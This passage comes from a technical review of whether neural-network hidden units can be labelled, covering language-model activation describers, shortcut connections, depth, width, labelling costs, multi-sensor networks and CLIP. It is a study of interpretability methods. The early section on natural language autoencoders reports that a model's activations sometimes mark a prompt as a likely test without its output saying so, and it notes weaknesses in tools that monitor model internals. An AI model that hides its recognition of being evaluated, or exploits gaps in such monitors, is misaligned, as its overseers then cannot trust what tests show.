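so 0 means no better than the mean and 1 means perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective can be met without readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. They also penalised the writer for drifting too far from that style.

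The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in Russian. In a separate test, the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's original activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

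Many of the individual statements are false, however. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs across several positions.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether accurate reconstruction requires true descriptions. The experiment used two systems for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began training on ordinary summaries and the other on deliberately false ones.

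| Starting summaries | Reconstruction after training | True claims before training | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The system whose summaries contained almost no true claims rebuilt the activations nearly as well, and training made the ordinary system's summaries less accurate. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, which probably explains why they worked so well for reconstruction. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, reached a reconstruction score of 0.67. This was a small model with little training data, and the Opus descriptions are clearly more accurate. But their reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so a more accurate description doesn't always give better reconstruction.

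Šekrst and Geld argue that the method's basic test is flawed because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does, as a serial number identifies a car. They apply this argument to Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6's activations sometimes represent a prompt as a possible test when its output doesn't mention one. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The same pattern would appear if the activations only tracked how artificial a prompt looked.

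Checking against known answers has problems too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that a model can pass existing tests for such describers by reading the conversation alone, and that describers often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's. In the paper's own comparison, an activation oracle's and a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the same activations had only a minority of concepts in common.

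Even an accurate description would differ from a unit label, because it covers a whole layer at one moment and changes with the next word. Finding out what a particular hidden unit does across all inputs would still take separate work.

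## What depth, width and shortcut connections do to labelling

As a network grows, it can become harder to label in three ways. The share of units without a good label may rise. Labelling may take more work, if only because there are more units. And even a complete and accurate set of labels may explain less of how the network reaches its output. Each of these needs separate evidence, because one can get worse while another improves. For example, a wider layer could give more concepts a unit of their own, which would lower the share of units without a good label but increase the total work of labelling.

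### Connections that bypass the hidden units

Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* (1993) is an early study of the gap between labels and explanation. It examined networks built by cascade-correlation, a training method that adds hidden units one at a time. Each new unit forms its own layer, and every unit feeds all later layers directly. Researchers had had some success with simpler networks by recording the hidden units' activations on every input and looking for patterns. Shultz and Elman argued that this method gives a partial picture at best when shortcut connections carry out so much of the computation.

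A network with shortcut connections can compute exclusive-or with one hidden unit. Inputs A and B feed the output unit directly with weights of +1, and the hidden unit computes AND and feeds the output unit with a weight of −2. The output turns on when its total exceeds 0.5. "AND" describes the hidden unit perfectly, but that unit's value alone doesn't determine the network's answer. The unit is off both when neither input is on, where the answer is 0, and when only A is on, where the answer is 1.

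Shultz and Elman therefore measured what every unit adds to the output, including the input units. They adapted a formula that Sanger had proposed in 1989. The contribution of unit *j* to output unit *k* on input *i* is

*c*ᵢⱼₖ = *w*ⱼₖ × *a*ᵢⱼ × 2*t*ₖᵢ

where *w*ⱼₖ is the weight between the two units, *a*ᵢⱼ is the activation of unit *j*, and *t*ₖᵢ is the correct output, coded as +0.5 or −0.5. The last factor is therefore just a plus or minus sign. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer, and a negative one pushes it away.

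| A | B | AND unit | Correct output | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of AND unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | on | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | on | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | off | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The last row shows what the hidden unit is for. Both direct connections push towards the wrong answer, and the AND unit cancels them.

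Larger networks produce too many contributions to read one by one, so Shultz and Elman summarised them with principal components analysis, which reduces many correlated numbers to a few underlying patterns called components. They trained three networks on a version of exclusive-or in which the inputs could take a range of values between 0 and 1. Although the networks differed in their number of hidden units and in the details of their components, two components were enough in each network to sort the 100 inputs into the four quadrants of the problem.

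They also trained networks to compare the sum or product of two digits with a third number. In the networks that only added, the hidden unit mainly separated "equal" from "unequal", a clear role that people can name. Networks that both added and multiplied separated the two operations as well as the possible answers. The hardest task was to tell apart two interlocking spirals, for which earlier cascade-correlation networks had needed 12 to 19 hidden units. The components picked out opposite sectors of the spirals, which suggests that the networks used the problem's symmetry.

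So the method recovered sensible distinctions from networks that differed in their hidden units. But most of the descriptions apply to components, each of which can involve many units. In the exclusive-or networks, the hidden units separated the quadrants jointly. The formula also uses the correct answer, which a network doesn't have when it runs. Shultz and Elman thought this obscured part of the solution to the spirals.

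Another limitation is that the formula counts only direct connections to the output. In the last row of the table, A's contribution is −1, although A also helps switch on the AND unit, which contributes +2. In a deeper network, more of a unit's influence passes through other units, and the formula assigns all of that influence to the last unit before the output.

### How routes multiply with depth

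The weights of a unit in the first hidden layer apply directly to the inputs, so they can describe what the unit does, as they do for the AND unit in exclusive-or. The weights of a unit in the fifth layer apply to units in the fourth, so a reader has to understand those units first. If a unit's description relies on the labels of five units below it, and each label has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about a third. Even correct labels leave the description ambiguous when the units below respond to several concepts each, as in the pair code.

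Network Dissection and similar procedures avoid this problem because they ignore how the network computes a unit's activations. Depth therefore doesn't automatically make labels worse, but it does make it harder to check a label against the network's connections and to use the labels to explain the output.

The number of routes from an input to the output grows exponentially with depth. In a network with *L* hidden layers of *n* units, a signal from one input passes through one unit in every layer, so it has *n*^*L* possible routes. If every unit also feeds all later layers, the signal can skip any layer, which gives it *n* + 1 options at each layer and (*n* + 1)^*L* routes in total.

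| Network with one output | Connections | Routes from all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 inputs, 3 layers of 4 units | 52 | 256 |
| The same with all shortcuts | 112 | 500 |
| 4 inputs, 6 layers of 4 units | 100 | 16,384 |
| The same with all shortcuts | 364 | 62,500 |
| 2 inputs, 19 layers of 1 unit | 21 | 2 |
| The same with all shortcuts | 230 | 1,048,576 |

The last row has the layout of the largest cascade-correlation networks for the spirals. Without shortcuts, its 19 hidden units would form a chain.

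The difficulty is smaller than these counts suggest, because nobody has to trace every route. Computing the network's output takes only one multiplication per connection, and a unit with an activation of zero blocks every route through it. Experiments are needed to find out how many routes noticeably affect a given output.

### Single units in a transformer's shared stream

Transformers have a shortcut around every component. Barez and colleagues write the residual stream after layer *ℓ*, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

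*h*_*ℓ* = *h*₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ)

where *h*₀ represents the input text and the sum runs over all layers up to *ℓ*. Attnₖ is the output of layer *k*'s attention heads, and MLPₖ is the output of its feed-forward block. Each component reads the running total and adds its own output to it. In a transformer with 12 layers, a signal can go through or around each of 24 such components, which gives almost 17 million routes before anyone counts individual units.

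The residual stream, like image layers without an activation function, has no operation that acts on single numbers, so nothing in the architecture favours keeping "dog" in one position. The hidden units inside a feed-forward block have an activation function, which makes them better candidates for labels.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that determine whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or a plural verb after a phrase like "The athlete that the managers like". They estimated each unit's effect on the choice, kept the units with the largest effects and fixed the others at their average activations. If the chosen units determine the verb, the model should still prefer the correct one as strongly as before, and fixing those units instead should remove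 the preference.

Circuits made of hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the blocks' outputs, which go straight into the residual stream. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 hidden units were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. The model has roughly 459,000 hidden units, though the count of 200 includes a unit again for each text position where it appears in the circuit. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

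This is good evidence that a huge number of possible routes doesn't rule out a short explanation. Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment about the capital of the state that contains Dallas with ordinary hidden units, and found small sets of them that affected steps such as going from a city to its state. But they chose the units by their effects on one narrow task with fixed sentence patterns, so the result doesn't show that most units have good labels. Barez and colleagues add that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour over a long answer remains hard to analyse.

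### Measurements in image networks

Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in deeper networks. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The order doesn't follow depth exactly, since VGG-16 has 16 layers and GoogLeNet has 22.

Width is a more serious complication, because a wider layer can match more concepts even if a smaller share of its units have labels. The layer in question has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in the 152-layer ResNet. If 150 of 256 units had labels in one network and 700 of 2,048 in another, the second would probably cover more concepts, but only 34% of its units would have labels, compared with 59% in the first.

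Bau and colleagues also varied width directly. They removed AlexNet's last fully connected layers and widened the highest convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point, while the numbers of labelled units and different concepts rose considerably. The number of concepts hardly rose further at 1,024 and 2,048 units. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached its limit for separating concepts, or that recognising scenes doesn't require more.

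Batch normalisation, which cost AlexNet many of its detectors, complicates the picture further, because ResNet uses it throughout and still came first.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that people could interpret units in larger networks no better than units in smaller ones. It compared nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then judged which of two new images activated it more. The study covered 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

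People chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network was easier than GoogLeNet, the smallest and one of the oldest. People did slightly worse on the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer.

The 80% accuracy applies only to the images with the most extreme activations. For two of the networks, the team repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the original test weren't reliably easy in these. People had evidently learned what a unit responds to most strongly, but much less about the rest of its behaviour.

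The task also doesn't require anyone to name a unit. A unit that responds to vertical rails would score well, and so could one that responds to both cats and cars, if both appeared among the nine examples.

A later study automated the test. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that judges how similar two images look to people. For each new image, they took its average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracted its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. With Δ⁺ for the image that really activates the unit more and Δ⁻ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

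*p* = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The average over 20 such tasks is the unit's score. Across single units, these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's results, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow.

They scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and the results point in several directions:

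- More accurate networks had lower average scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6.
- Within networks, scores started high, dipped over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily and fell again in the last tenth.
- Wider layers scored higher, though this trend comes from averages over just five groups of layers, and width may go along with depth.
- GoogLeNet had the highest average of all.

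The networks' average unit scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and much of the difference came from the worst units. In the networks whose units varied most, a separate group of units scored only slightly above guessing, while the best units scored about equally well in every network. The size of that low-scoring group is closer than an average to a measure of how many units lack a good description. But a network's accuracy isn't the same as its size, so the study doesn't show that growth by itself produces such units.

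Gupta and Kumar report that polysemanticity increases with depth. They compared two late stages of a 50-layer ResNet and found that the median index in the deeper stage was higher than that of three-quarters of the units in the earlier one. Even if their baseline had no problems, deeper units could score higher without responding to more unrelated things, because their patches are easier to name and match object classes better. The top units in the earlier stage respond to textures such as fur and stripes, which occur in many classes, while those in the deeper stage respond to things like dog faces and car wheels.

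### Measurements in larger models

In language models, units in early layers seem easiest to label. Bills and colleagues' scores fell in later layers and in larger models. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) adds that most of the 1,000 best-scoring units came from the first few layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that summarises the texts activating a unit as a graph of word patterns. The method's precision and recall are high in early layers and gradually fall in later ones, but it works only for an uncommon type of transformer.

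*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), the most informative study of size, followed units that appear in more than one model. It ran the same inputs through two separately trained models and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other. Two units counted as shared if each was the other's closest match. The language models had up to 30 billion weights and the image models up to 5 billion.

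The number of shared units grew in proportion to *N*^α, where *N* is the total number of units and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest language models have about 50 times as many units as the smallest (2 million compared with 40,000). They would therefore have 7 to 15 times as many shared units, and the fraction of units that are shared would fall to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest models. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

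Shared units also became more selective as the models grew, while other units did not. In the image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated each unit had a single visual feature in common. The proportion of units whose images did rose with model size among shared units and fell among the rest. In the language models, shared units promoted a narrower set of words as model size increased.

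One of the best shared units, in a model with 6.9 billion weights, picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages with an F1 of 0.98. A unit that was not shared but had also been active on JavaScript reached only 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as a matter of limited capacity. In their mathematical model, the feature with importance rank *r* has importance *r*^(−β), with β above 1, and the network has a budget proportional to *N* for separating features from one another. It chooses how cleanly to isolate each feature, *s*ᵣ, so as to maximise

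Σᵣ *r*^(−β) log(1 + *s*ᵣ)

within that budget. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings less and less benefit. A larger network spends part of its extra budget on features it has already isolated and part on new ones, so the number of well-isolated features grows only as *N*^(1/β). Values of β between about 1.4 and 2 give the observed exponents.

The mathematical model assumes networks of every size have more features than units, so it can't show that concepts really outnumber units as networks grow. Whether a unit is shared is also a separate question from whether it has a good label, and the measures of selectivity are rough. Still, this is the strongest evidence that the proportion of easily nameable units falls with network size, and it also shows that their number rises.

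The trend may depend on the network's design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained models designed around human-understandable concepts over a thousandfold range of computing power, and all four of its measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. In *Sparse Transformer*, manual inspection matched each of 20 randomly chosen units to a specific concept, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

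### Why the trends disagree

Much of the disagreement over whether deeper units are easier to label probably comes from which labels are available. Broden, the dataset that supplies Network Dissection's labels, has few that fit the lowest layers of an image network, so the method does better in higher layers, where objects and parts appear. In a language model, the early layers respond mostly to particular words, which are easy to write down, and the later layers respond to more abstract patterns. Labels can therefore improve with depth in image networks and get worse in language models, even if the units in both respond equally consistently.

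Changes during training also show that the measures capture different things. Bau and colleagues saw object and part detectors begin to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps, roughly one pass through the images. In a 50-layer ResNet, Zimmermann and colleagues' automated score peaked after the first pass and then declined as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and later replaces them with more complex ones. A blue detector is very predictable but adds only one colour to the list of concepts, while an object detector adds something new but may be harder to recognise from examples.

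*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) notes that researchers largely gave up reading single units, partly because lists of units had no stated threshold and readings from one study did not carry over to the next. It argues that these readings can still be proper measurements if researchers state the inputs, the unit of measurement and the conditions under which the reading is valid. Few of the comparisons of depth and size meet that standard, so their trends can't simply be averaged.

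### What labelling costs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that running their test on all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The later study estimated that testing its 70 million units with people would cost over a billion dollars.

Language models have made labels far cheaper to produce. The 2023 figures in the table come from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* and cover five versions of the prompt for each unit. The 2024 figure comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The 2026 figures come from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, in which a language model tests and revises each explanation four times.

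| Task | Reported cost | Cost per unit or feature |
|---|---|---|
| People test GoogLeNet's units | $25,000 for about 7,000 | $3.60 |
| GPT-4 writes explanations (2023) | $200 per 1,000 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 simulates activations and scores explanations (2023) | $80 per 1,000 | $0.08 |
| A small model scores explanations by text similarity (2024) | $50 per 100,000 | $0.0005 |
| A small model explains and revises (2026) | $6 per 1,000 | $0.006 |
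| A frontier model explains and revises (2026) | Under $125 per 1,000 | Under $0.13 |

The tasks differ, so the rows aren't direct substitutes. At the 2026 rates, labels for 7,000 units would cost between $42 and about $900. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports a similar range for a whole set of GPT-2 features, from $65 with a small model to $1,088 with a larger one.

Scoring has become cheaper in the same way. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that EleutherAI's system is roughly 150 times cheaper than OpenAI's, partly because it checks only whether a text activates the feature. However, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in public evaluation data that people could use to inflate these cheaper scores.

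Human checks have also become cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* cut the estimated cost of comparing five labelling methods from $108,000 to $720, largely by choosing more carefully which images to show the raters. The comparison doesn't check every label in a network.

The cost of labelling units grows in proportion to their number, but the number of possible relationships between them grows much faster. GoogLeNet's 7,000 units form about 24.5 million pairs. If describing how two units interact cost as much as one of the cheaper 2026 labels, covering every pair would cost about $147,000. For a language model with 2 million units, it would cost about $12 billion. Most pairs have little to do with each other, and Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 units for verb agreement. However, researchers have to search for the relevant units again for each behaviour they want to explain.

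## What many sensors do to labelling

Deeper and wider networks have more units to label, and adding sensors means each unit has to be tested under more conditions. A robot may combine cameras, microphones, range finders, touch sensors and written instructions, and a single hidden unit can receive signals from all of them. The unit's response to one sensor may then depend on the others, and labelled data rarely covers all the sensors together.

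Suppose a network has a camera and a microphone, and one of its units is active when a dog is in view or a dog is barking, but not both. In a silent room, the unit looks like a perfect dog detector. If barking plays throughout the test, the unit is active only when no dog is in view. If each condition holds independently half the time, the label "dog in view" has 50% precision and 50% recall, no better than chance. An accurate label exists ("dog seen or heard, but not both"), but finding it requires annotations of both the pictures and the sounds.

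### How many combinations there are

Suppose a machine has six sensors, and people can name ten conditions for each, such as ten kinds of sound for the microphone. The table shows how much data a labeller would need to have 50 examples of each case.

| What the data must cover | Number | Examples at 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition of every sensor | 6 × 10 = 60 | 3,000 |
| Every pair of conditions from two different sensors | 15 × 100 = 1,500 | 75,000 |
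| Every full combination of six conditions | 10⁶ = 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 |

The first two rows need fewer recordings than they appear to, because a recording from all six sensors covers six single conditions and 15 pairs at once. If the recordings are well balanced, 500 could cover the first row and about 5,000 could cover the second. The last row still needs 50 million, because each recording covers only one full combination. At ten seconds per recording, marking them all would take one person about 70 years of full-time work.

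Which row applies depends on how the unit combines its sensors. If its activation is a sum of separate contributions, one per sensor, then 55 numbers (a baseline and nine differences for each sensor) describe its response to all million combinations. The dog unit's activation isn't such a sum, because barking reverses the effect of seeing a dog. When sensors feed a hidden layer directly, each unit adds their separate contributions before applying its activation function, so only that function can make one sensor's effect depend on another sensor. Units in later layers can combine sensors in more complicated ways.

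The million combinations are also an upper limit, because most never occur and many units may depend on only a few sensors. If only one combination in a thousand occurs, 50,000 examples are enough. For a unit that depends on only two of the six sensors, there are just 100 combinations to test, which takes 5,000 examples.

Having many sensors can also make units harder to label. Sensor readings are usually correlated because the sensors register the same events. If every dog in the data barks, and no barking is recorded without a dog in view, we can't tell from the data whether a unit responds to the sight or the sound. The difference can matter when a sensor fails, for example when fog blocks the camera's view but the microphone still works. Labelling a unit also requires finding out which sensors don't affect it. A unit that is active only when the camera shows a road and the range finder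 detects an obstacle will seem unaffected by the range finder in any test without a road.

### ALVINN's road detectors

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small network that combined sensors and had hidden units people could interpret. The network steered a converted van along a path through Carnegie Mellon University's campus. Its 1,217 inputs came from a 30-by-32 camera image, an 8-by-32 image from a laser range finder, and one value indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. All of these inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units for steering directions and one for the road's relative brightness. After training on 1,200 artificial road scenes, the network chose a steering direction within two steps of the correct one on about 90% of new scenes.

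Pomerleau's networks had only one hidden layer, so he could draw each unit's weights as pictures. In a network trained on roads of one width, a typical unit responded both to a light road slightly left of centre and to one slightly right of centre. Its range-finder weights were consistent with this, since obstacles in the middle of the scene, where those roads would lie, lowered its activation and obstacles at the sides raised it. Its outgoing weights supported both a slight left turn and a slight right turn. When the training roads varied in width, a typical unit instead responded to the left edge of a dark road and supported a wide range of directions, because the correct direction also depends on where the right edge is.

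For the two-road unit, the second sensor, a range finder, made interpretation easier because its weights supported what the camera weights suggested. But it contributed little to the driving. When Pomerleau replaced its input with a constant image free of obstacles, the van did not drive noticeably worse. A full description of the unit would mention obstacles, although the network hardly needed that information to follow a road. Pomerleau expected the range finder to matter much more off the road.

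The most detailed analysis of ALVINN's units concerns a later version with only one sensor per network. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, gave each network a single input grid, which could take images from a camera or a laser. Weight pictures were not always enough to explain even these simpler networks. One unit looked like a detector for the left edge of the road, except for some large weights on the far right of the image that Pomerleau found puzzling. Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993), in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*, presented a more systematic method, which Pomerleau's thesis describes in three steps:

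1. Show the network a road at many positions and orientations, and record the hidden unit's activation, which ranges from −1 to 1.
2. For each image, find the output unit for the correct steering direction and the weight that connects the hidden unit to it.
3. Multiply the activation by the weight. The product is the hidden unit's contribution to the correct answer.

Shultz and Elman calculate contributions using the same product. In one network with four hidden units, two units raised the correct output, while the other two lowered it for almost every road. Activations alone didn't show why training had kept the second pair, one of which responded to a wide range of roads. Pomerleau then calculated the contributions to a wrong output, 15 steps away from the correct one, and found that this pair suppressed it, especially on roads that called for a gentle turn. A label based only on what activates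 such a unit would leave out its role in suppressing wrong outputs.

The method also revealed a fault that was hard to see in the weights. A network trained on a stretch of road without left turns strongly suppressed the correct output whenever a left turn was needed.

Sensitivity analysis works only if the input varies smoothly along a few known dimensions, and every sensor adds more dimensions. Testing 20 steps each for the road's position and orientation takes 400 images. Adding an obstacle's position and distance, also at 20 steps each, would raise that to 160,000.

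The 1992 system avoided this problem by combining sensors outside the networks. Three sensors supplied five driving networks, and a set of rules chose between the networks' steering directions. The rules gave little importance to the obstacle network when its output was to go straight, and gave it priority when its output was a sharp turn. People could easily read how the sensors interacted because the rules were written by hand.

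### Brain cells that respond to combinations

A network that learns to combine its sensors may need units that respond to combinations, as the OR–AND network needs its AND unit. Brain cells with mixed selectivity can also respond to combinations. When the selectivity is non-linear, a cell's response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts.

Recordings from two monkeys suggest that this property is useful. The monkeys had to remember which two objects appeared on a screen and in what order, and then either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. With four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks, the experiment had 24 conditions. Researchers analysed 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex and estimated how many ways of splitting the conditions into two groups could be reproduced from a weighted sum of the cells' activity. In larger populations,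 which they simulated from the recorded cells, all of the roughly 16.8 million splits could be reproduced. When each simulated cell responded to only one aspect of the task, fewer than 256 could be.

When the monkeys made mistakes in reproducing the sequence, the number of possible splits fell, even though the cells' activity still identified both objects. The drop came from the non-linear part of the responses. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that cells without a simple label can be useful rather than just disordered. The experiment was purely visual, so the cells mixed objects and tasks, not several senses.

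Other recordings suggest that such cells are less dominant. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited non-linear selectivity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, though more in the prefrontal. In an experiment that did combine two senses, the brain mostly added their signals. Coen, Sit and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions*, trained 17 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a pattern or a sound came from the left or the right. A six-parameter formula that added the visual and auditory evidence predicted the mice's choices about as well as a 25-parameter formula that treated each combination separately. Recordings from more than 14,000 cells showed that a frontal area also added the two signals after training. A cell that adds signals this way needs a description for each sense, but not for each combination.

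Training can align a cell's visual and auditory preferences. *Auditory cortex learns to discriminate audiovisual cues through selective multisensory enhancement* reports that, in trained rats, 48 of 55 cells with both auditory responses and a visual preference favoured the same visual cue, the one that matched the sound these cells usually preferred. Cells that responded only to vision split almost evenly, 12 to 13. But alignment isn't guaranteed. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* cites work by Raposo and colleagues in which parietal cells responded to a mix of the animal's choice and the sense that carried the cue, without forming distinct groups.

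### Pictures, drawings and written names in CLIP

The best-known artificial units that respond to one subject in several forms come from CLIP, an OpenAI system with an image network and a text network trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its caption. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a unit in the image network that responds to photographs of Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". A person detector in an older image network responded to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings or text.

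Goh and colleagues inspected 50 units from the last convolutional layer and could interpret 38 (76%). Nine more were polysemantic but had parts they could name, and they could not interpret the remaining three. The units were also useful for classification, since a classifier using an average of only three units per class ranked the correct ImageNet class in its top five 56.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that one label can describe a unit that responds to very different-looking inputs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of many sensors, because photographs, drawings and written names all reach the image network as pixels. To show that captions made the units easier to name, someone would also have to count nameable units in the same network trained without captions.

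The labels fit best at the strongest activations. Goh and colleagues sorted about 650 images for a Donald Trump unit by hand. Of the images that activated the unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% related to Trump, but the unit also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence. An East Africa unit responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its much more common medium activations mostly reflected the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

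Models that read text in pictures may also develop a new kind of polysemantic unit. One unit responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which look similar in writing but have little else in common. Goh and colleagues suggest that the overlap between such concepts starts in one form, such as writing, and then spreads to others, although they haven't ruled out coincidence.

Some concepts have no unit of their own. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found neither a San Francisco unit nor a neat combination of units such as "California" and "city". The paper also describes a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". Adding those characters to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, so the link between written and pictured concepts affects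 the output.

### Separate features for pictures and words

Models that receive pictures and text as separate inputs are a closer test. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes some hidden units that respond to parts of images, some that respond to words, and some that respond to the same concept in both. In its examples, activations predicted from the explanations closely match the real ones, but examples can't establish how common each kind of unit is.

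Most recent work examines features learned by sparse autoencoders instead. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) finds that most features respond mainly to images or mainly to text. Pictures of the sky and the word "sky", for example, may activate different features. Pairs of related features, which the paper calls bridges, connect the two groups.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) attributes this split to a concept having different directions in the model for pictures and text. Suppose the two directions for "sky" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A single feature halfway between them has a similarity of 0.89 with each and leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained. Two features can reconstruct both directions exactly, and only one has to be active at a time, so the penalty on active features does little to prevent the split. Each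 feature may be easy to name, but someone still has to discover that both represent the same concept. The paper's method trains separate autoencoders for pictures and text, then matches their features.

The size of the split between image features and text features depends on the method used to find them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compared autoencoders on four vision-language models, including CLIP. Standard autoencoders mostly learned features that responded only to images or only to text. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which picks features one after another, learned many more that responded to both.

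In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), a language model tried to summarise what each feature of the studied model responded to in pictures and in text. Among features with at least one clear summary, the share with only a picture summary was highest in layer 15, at 58.1%. This percentage excludes features for which the language model found no clear summary, so it doesn't measure how many features resist labelling.

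*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found more features shared between pictures and text in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. For most of the ImageNet classes it examined, some of the top 1% of features for pictures were also in the top 1% for text. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. Some of the overlap could come from features that respond to almost anything.

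Features that respond to only one kind of input may cover what the other kind leaves out. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), picture-only features mostly responded to backgrounds and layouts rather than to objects mentioned in the text, while text-only features responded to expressions of doubt and inference, such as "implies that". A labeller who relied on captions would have few words for the picture-only features. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that some strong single-input features had no obvious interpretation, though others were surprisingly clear.

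The data requirements are also higher than for text alone. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained its autoencoder on 1.5 billion pieces of image and text data, and stresses that the image-text pairs must be high quality and that the two kinds of data must be balanced.

### Sound and robot control

Hidden units that link sensory input to words can affect a model's answers. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) describes work by Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) on a language model trained only on text and then connected to an image network. Some of the language model's hidden units turned visual signals into matching words, and ablating these units changed the captions. The 2026 paper looks for units shared by sound and text, including units for voice qualities and non-speech sounds, and tests them by changing their activations.

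Robot-control models add a further difficulty, because their features may track what the robot is doing rather than anything a camera shows. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) studies models that receive a camera image at each step and a written instruction that stays the same throughout an attempt. Researchers can therefore see how the instruction affects a feature's response to the camera only by comparing attempts with different instructions.

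*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) scores features against events in the robot's behaviour. It warns that a robot can complete a task without any general understanding of it, so researchers shouldn't assume that its features will be clean. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 attempts and looked for features linked to success or failure. With that many features, about 100 would pass an uncorrected 5% significance test by chance.

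None of these studies measures what happens to labels when a network gains a sensor. Pomerleau's test with a constant range image comes closest, but it measured driving rather than labels, and the network had already trained with both sensors. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical networks with one, two, three or more sensors and compare the share of units with a label that still fits on new recordings. Those recordings would have to include cases where the sensors give conflicting information.
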